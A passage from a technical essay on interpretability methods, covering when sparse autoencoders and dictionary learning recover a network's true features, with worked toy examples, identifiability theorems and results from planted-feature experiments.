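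Any two features share about 100 neurons. If both are active, each shared neuron receives 2 and outputs 1. If only one is active, each receives 1 and outputs 0. The average output of the shared neurons is therefore the AND. Other active features add some error. About a tenth of the shared neurons also connect to any given third feature, so if that feature is active along with only one of the pair, the average is about 0.1 when it should be 0.

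With 1,000 input features, a linear readout can estimate the AND of each of the roughly half-million pairs from 10,000 neurons in an untrained layer. No later layer needs any of these ANDs, but a probe would find "in French and about food" as easily as a property the network depends on.

Intervening on the activations is a better test, but the animal network shows that it also has limits. Adding the "giraffe" atom to the activation for a bear would make the drawn animal much taller, and in that respect more like a giraffe, because the atom points mostly along the height axis. The later layers use the direction in the sense that they respond to it, but they have no giraffe variable. Steering Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge latent is ambiguous in the same way. To show that a latent is a unit of the computation, one would have to predict what happens for combinations absent from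 the data, as with the unicorn, and compare that prediction with one made from a description in other variables.

### Directions that later layers use

The clearest recent evidence that a network uses particular directions comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026 with a shorter account, *A global workspace in language models*. The paper's central idea comes from neuroscience, which distinguishes brain activity that a person can describe, control and reason with from other brain activity. In Claude, a component of the activations called the J-space plays a comparable role for concepts that the model can put into words.

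The J-space holds 6 to 7% of the variance of the activations but accounted for most of the effect in the interventions. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost abilities such as deliberate reasoning. Most of what a language model does therefore depends on the rest of the activation.

The model also uses this component for several different computations. Once "France" is active in it, the model can give the capital, the currency or the continent. In the animal network, by contrast, no later step takes "giraffe" as an input. "France" might still consist of finer variables that always change together in these tests.

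The J-space's small share of the variance matters for sparse autoencoders because they are trained on squared error. A dictionary could explain 93% of the variance in these activations, and so score very well on reconstruction, while leaving out the J-space entirely, even though the reasoning depends on it.

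## Whether a good sparse fit finds the true components

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still leave out what the network relies on. Even if every data vector x is exactly a sparse sum of n fixed directions, a dictionary that reproduces the data closely with few active coefficients can have the wrong atoms. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes finding the code s for each x when the dictionary D is already known from finding D itself.

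### When the atoms are known

Take two codes s and s′ that each have at most k nonzero entries and produce the same x. Then D(s − s′) = 0, and the difference s − s′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, the difference must be zero, so the two codes are the same. The smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent is the spark of the dictionary, and the condition for unique codes is

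spark(D) > 2k

Barin-Pacela and colleagues credit this condition to Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*.

Three atoms at 120 degrees to each other in a plane have a spark of 3, because any two are linearly independent and all three add up to zero. For k = 1 the condition holds, so if x is (1, 0) and only one atom is active, it must be the first atom with strength 1. For k = 2 the condition fails. The sum of the first two atoms, each with strength 1, is (0.5, 0.87), and the third atom with strength −1 gives the same result. This ambiguity disappears if coefficients can't be negative, as in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). But equal activity in all three atoms still gives (0, 0), the same as no activity.

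In higher dimensions the condition is easy to meet. Random directions in m dimensions almost surely have a spark of m + 1, so a layer of 768 dimensions allows unique codes with up to 384 active atoms. Finding the unique code is harder because, as Donoho and Elad point out, it generally takes a combinatorial search. The practical substitute is to minimize the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This works only for sparser codes. If k of the n atoms are active, k log(n/k) must be roughly below the layer's width.

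### When the atoms are unknown

Without a sparsity constraint on the codes, the data don't determine the dictionary D. For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM with the codes M⁻¹s produces the same data as D with the codes s. Most choices of M turn sparse codes into dense ones, so requiring sparse codes rules those choices out. The order and scale of the atoms remain undetermined.

With k = 1, every data vector lies on one of n lines through the origin. Any dictionary of n atoms that reproduces the data with one active atom per vector must have one atom on each line, so the data determine the atoms. With k = 2, the data lie on planes, one for each pair of atoms. Atom 1 lies on the line where the plane for atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane for atoms 1 and 3. Finding the atoms this way requires enough data to identify the planes. Any two vectors span some plane, but a third is very unlikely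 to lie in it by chance, so three vectors in one plane probably combine the same two atoms.

Aharon and co-workers proved a theorem based on this idea in 2006. They assumed that every combination of k atoms occurs in at least k + 1 data vectors, that these vectors have no accidental dependencies among them, and that any rival dictionary meets the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, dropped the assumption about the rival. They proved that if the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the data contain k + 1 randomly drawn codes for every combination of k atoms, then with probability one any n atoms that reproduce the data exactly with k-sparse codes are the true atoms, up to order and scale.

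That takes

(k + 1) × (number of ways to choose k atoms from n)

data vectors. For 10 atoms with 2 active, there are 45 pairs, so 135 vectors are enough. For 3,072 atoms with 64 active, there are about 10¹³⁴ combinations, far more than any data set could contain. Hillar and Sommer note that in experiments, learning succeeds with less data than their bounds ask for. Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, extended the guarantees to noisy data. They also showed that some or all of the atoms are recoverable when the researcher has overestimated the size of the dictionary, or when only a polynomial number of combinations occur.

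All these theorems concern a fit that has already succeeded. They don't guarantee that a training algorithm will find such a fit, and Hillar and Sommer say that convergence is hard to prove because the problem is usually non-convex.

Independent component analysis (ICA), where D is square and invertible, requires the coefficients to be statistically independent, with at most one of them Gaussian, but they don't have to be sparse. Comon set out this condition in 1994. No more than one can be Gaussian because two independent Gaussian coefficients with equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

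### Photographs

Photographs don't meet ICA's condition that the coefficients be independent, because the coefficients of nearby filters depend on the same local contrast. The theorems about sparse coding don't strictly apply either, because they require exact reconstruction from a finite set of atoms. Olshausen and Field's fit left an error of 10% of the variance, and an edge can have any position and angle, so a finite set of atoms can't include every edge.

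Some evidence nevertheless suggests that the sparse codes of photographs are reproducible. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed patches of 16 by 16 pixels to 128 numbers each. A dictionary fitted to the compressed vectors had atoms that looked random. But when the experimenters correlated the inferred coefficients with the original patches, they got back the familiar striped atoms, so the sparse fit had undone the compression without access to the matrix.

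This is superposition constructed deliberately, and it is encouraging for work on networks, where the atoms also don't resemble anything recognizable. But it doesn't show that stripes are causes of the images. Both fits used the same photographs and assumed sparseness, so they could agree on a convenient description that doesn't correspond to anything in the scene.

### Activations

For activations, the true number of features and the number active at once are both unknown, so nobody can check the conditions directly. One condition, that features occur in enough different combinations, is doubtful even without those numbers. Suppose a network has a direction A for "animal" and a perpendicular direction B for "dog", and "dog" never occurs without "animal". The activations are then A + B for dogs and A for other animals. A dictionary with atoms A and B fits them perfectly, but so does one with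 atoms A and A + B. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two dictionaries, because that would require an activation with B but not A.

A sparsity penalty makes this worse because it selects the second dictionary, just as it selected the single diagonal atom for the vector (1, 1). If A and B have the same length, the learned "dog" atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the network's own "dog" direction, and the "animal" latent is inactive for dogs.

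Klindt and colleagues try to justify the linear part of the model with a theorem published by Reizinger and co-workers in 2024. The theorem covers networks trained to classify objects that consist of a continuous encoder followed by a linear classifier. If the data come from a suitable process in which examples cluster around class centers, and training reaches the lowest possible loss, then the map from the latent variables of the world to the activations is linear. This would give a theoretical reason to expect x = Ds, which most work on SAEs assumes.

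However, the theorem requires the activations to have as many dimensions as there are latent variables, and in superposition they have fewer. The variables in the theorem also lie on the surface of a sphere and are often dense, whereas the next step of the argument needs sparse ones. The theorem therefore proves linearity only where sparse coding isn't needed. Klindt and colleagues list this mismatch among their open questions.

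One proposed way to judge a dictionary without knowing the true features is to measure how interpretable it is. This assumes that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. A network that draws animals is a counterexample. Its true features are quantities such as height and furriness, but "giraffe", a particular mixture of them, is at least as easy to understand.

### Planting the answer

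Researchers don't know the true components of real data, but they can test recovery on data built from directions they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data vector a sum of about 20 of them, with strengths close to 1 and no noise. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct average number active. They counted a direction as recovered if some atom in the trained SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

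When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents active on every input, while BatchTopK keeps 20 active per input on average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves fewer alternative representations for training to find.

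Korznikov and colleagues also made the frequencies uneven, so that a few directions were common and most were rare. All four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of the activity, while each direction in the rarer half appears in fewer than one vector in 2,200. Recovering the rare directions therefore does little to reduce the squared error that the fit minimizes.

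TopK's success on the even data shows that the directions were identifiable from the data, so the other SAEs failed for some other reason. The data had no noise, so the true dictionary would have explained 100% of the variance, and 67% was a sign that something had gone wrong. In a real network, the researcher doesn't know what the true dictionary would score and so can't treat 67% as a warning.

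The reconstruction is even less impressive when compared with what random atoms can achieve. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. Subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes about 12% of the squared length. If each remainder behaves like a fresh random vector, 20 such steps remove about 90%. A limit of 20 active latents out of 3,200 therefore barely restricts the fit in 100 dimensions, and the procedure works equally well on Gaussian noise, which has no components to find.

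The test may also be harder than the real problem. With 20 of 3,200 features active, k log(n/k) is about 101, roughly equal to the width of 100, so sparse optimization could perform poorly even with the true dictionary. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to Gemma-2-2B have 160 of 73,728 latents active, which gives about 980, well below the layer's 2,304 dimensions. If the network's features are about as numerous and as sparse as those latents, recovering them should be easier than in the planted test. But the planted features were independent, and Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make recovery harder.

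### Encoders and searches

An SAE may miss the true components because its encoder has to compute the whole code in a single step. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) proved that an encoder consisting of one linear map and a simple non-linearity can't match the best sparse inference when features outnumber dimensions and at least two can be active, even if the correct code is recoverable in principle. They call this shortfall the amortization gap.

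The three directions at 120 degrees show why. Suppose at most two are active, each with strength 1. The first latent should equal 1 whenever the first atom is active, whether alone, with the second, or with the third. The latent is ReLU(w·x + b), so adding the second atom must leave w·x unchanged, which makes w perpendicular to the second atom. By the same argument, w is perpendicular to the third. Only the zero vector in the plane is perpendicular to both, and with w = 0 the latent has the same value for every input, so it can't indicate whether the first atom is active. A search can still identify the active atoms, because each data vector lies either along the one active atom or between the two active ones.

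O'Neill and Klindt tested encoders on artificial data with 16 features, 3 of them active, in 8 dimensions. Encoders with an extra hidden layer predicted the true codes better than the standard encoder, and widening the hidden layer improved the predictions further. So a better encoder helps when the rest of the problem is solved.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much of the failure a better encoder could fix. They trained on some combinations of features and tested on others. For example, the first feature might occur with the second in training, and the second with the third, but the first with the third only in the test. An encoder can learn which features usually occur together and then encode a new pair incorrectly. A search that starts from scratch on each input doesn't learn these patterns, so it avoids this source of error.

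With the true dictionary, the search recovered the codes almost perfectly at every size tested, including on new combinations. With an SAE's learned dictionary, the errors remained, because many of the atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. The encoder's shortcut contributed to the errors, but the dictionary was the main problem. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between searching for codes and updating atoms as Olshausen and Field did, found better atoms in small problems but also failed when the number of features grew large.

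Real activations come with no true dictionary to compare against, so the codes were tested on how well they could be used to classify texts. The search with a learned dictionary beat TopK autoencoders on all eight data sets for Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method to beat a probe on the raw activations. These results make the search look more useful, but they are not evidence that it recovers the true components, since to classify texts well, codes only need to carry the right information.

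Together with the planted test, this indicates that most of the failure comes from learning the atoms. It is stronger evidence against the dictionaries than against the superposition hypothesis, because a network could store features as the hypothesis describes even if current methods fail to find them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise argue that SAEs' poor results on new data don't count against the hypothesis.

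### A lower loss for the wrong dictionary

In the planted data, which had no noise, no dictionary could reconstruct the vectors better than the true one. A wrong dictionary can reconstruct noisy data better than the true one and reach a lower loss. Makelov and colleagues saw SAEs split single variables among many latents on their name-copying task, and they built toy models to explain the splitting.

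Suppose a yes-or-no variable places each activation at (10, 0, t) or (0, 10, t), where t is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The correct dictionary has two atoms, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A competing dictionary has 1,000 atoms, 500 for each value of the variable, spread along the third coordinate so that one of them points almost exactly at any given activation. The energy is the same as in the image model, squared error plus λ times total activity, with λ = 1.

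| | Two atoms | 1,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per input | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared error | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Average activity | 9.50 | 9.55 |
| Energy | 10.75 | 9.80 |

The rival dictionary does better because it reconstructs the noise, though it needs slightly more activity. Limiting the number of active latents doesn't change this, since both dictionaries use one. Raising the penalty doesn't either, because the two-atom dictionary would do better only if λ exceeded 20, and its latents would then be off. The rival would also do better on new data, because the noise there has the same distribution.

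The objective itself favors too many atoms, so better training would make the problem worse. Limiting the width of the dictionary would prevent it, but the researcher would have to know the right width in advance. The image model has the same weakness, because enlarging a dictionary for photographs improves the fit without revealing any new kind of cause.

### What dictionaries leave unexplained

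SAEs leave a sizable part of real activations unexplained, up to 35% of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet. In their survey, Shi and colleagues call this remainder "dark matter." It might be noise, rare features that the dictionary is too small to include, dense quantities, or structure that isn't a sum of directions.

The SAEs left about 30% of the variance unexplained even on the planted data, which were exactly sparse and free of noise. A large unexplained remainder is therefore not evidence that activations violate the sparse model.

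The rate at which the remainder shrinks as dictionaries grow may be more informative. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which introduced a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, found regular scaling laws for the size and sparsity of SAEs, according to O'Neill and Klindt. But fits to structureless data would also improve regularly, so regular improvement is not evidence of sparse structure. If the data were pure Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions, 64 greedy steps like those above with a dictionary of random atoms would leave about 69% of the variance unexplained with a million atoms and about 62% with 33.5 million. If part of the activations behaved like this, its unexplained variance would shrink so slowly that it would look like a fixed floor over any range of dictionary sizes a laboratory could feasibly train.

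If the activations were exactly sparse and the encoder good enough, the error should fall to nearly zero once the dictionary had an atom for every feature. If the curve flattens out well above zero, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the curve doesn't show which.

Some of the remainder may come from relations between features. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a picture with a blue triangle and a red square. If the network only added its directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", a picture with a blue square and a red triangle would produce the same activation. To distinguish the two pictures, the network must also encode which color goes with which shape. A dictionary with only the four atoms would leave this information in the remainder, while a larger dictionary might represent it with atoms such as "blue triangle".

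### Hierarchies and curves

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests SAEs on data whose features form a tree, like "animal" and "dog" above. The directions for a parent and its children are perpendicular, while directions at the same level can overlap. Studies of language models have found a similar arrangement. Standard SAEs, including a kind designed for hierarchies, did not reproduce this pattern of overlaps in artificial data with a known tree.

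An alternative encoder found the true components by picking atoms one at a time, as Perrinet's algorithm did with edges in photographs. Because each choice depends on what the previous ones left unexplained, this encoder can find features that no single linear map could read. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites evidence that such features exist, including "onion-like" representations that Csordás and co-workers found in networks trained on a simple copying task. Choosing an encoder therefore means choosing what kind of structure to look for, and a poor fit may result from the wrong choice.

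Circular features raise a more basic difficulty, because a continuous circle has no correct set of atoms. In the earlier example, twelve atoms spaced 30 degrees apart represent the time of year. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle, turning all twelve atoms by 10 degrees does not change the average error or sparseness. The descriptions of the latents shift by about ten days and remain just as clear. Every rotation of the atoms fits equally well, so the data can't determine a unique dictionary.

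This may partly explain why Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Klindt and colleagues suggest instead that the cause is SAEs' poor inference and optimization. They also cite studies in which sparse codes from different networks converged on similar concepts. Comparing dictionaries from several training runs is still a useful check. An atom that appears in only one run is either a failure of training or one of many equally good choices, so researchers should not treat it as the network's own unit.

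One reply is that a circle can consist of ordinary sparse features that are correlated with their neighbors, as in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder for word lists. This is plausible for the names of the months, because there are only twelve. Twelve atoms, each pointing at one month, reconstruct the months exactly, and turning the atoms by 15 degrees would create an error of 6.7%, so the atoms are identifiable.

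The sparse fit would choose these twelve atoms even if the network treated the month as an angle, because the fit penalizes the total size of the coefficients. Two perpendicular axes also reconstruct the twelve points exactly, but their coefficients have an average total size of 1.24, against 1 for the twelve atoms. A researcher could test whether the network uses an angle by moving an activation along the circle to a point between two months. If it does, the result of a calculation such as "four months later" should move smoothly with the activation. If the network has separate features for the months, the result would more likely switch from one answer to the next.
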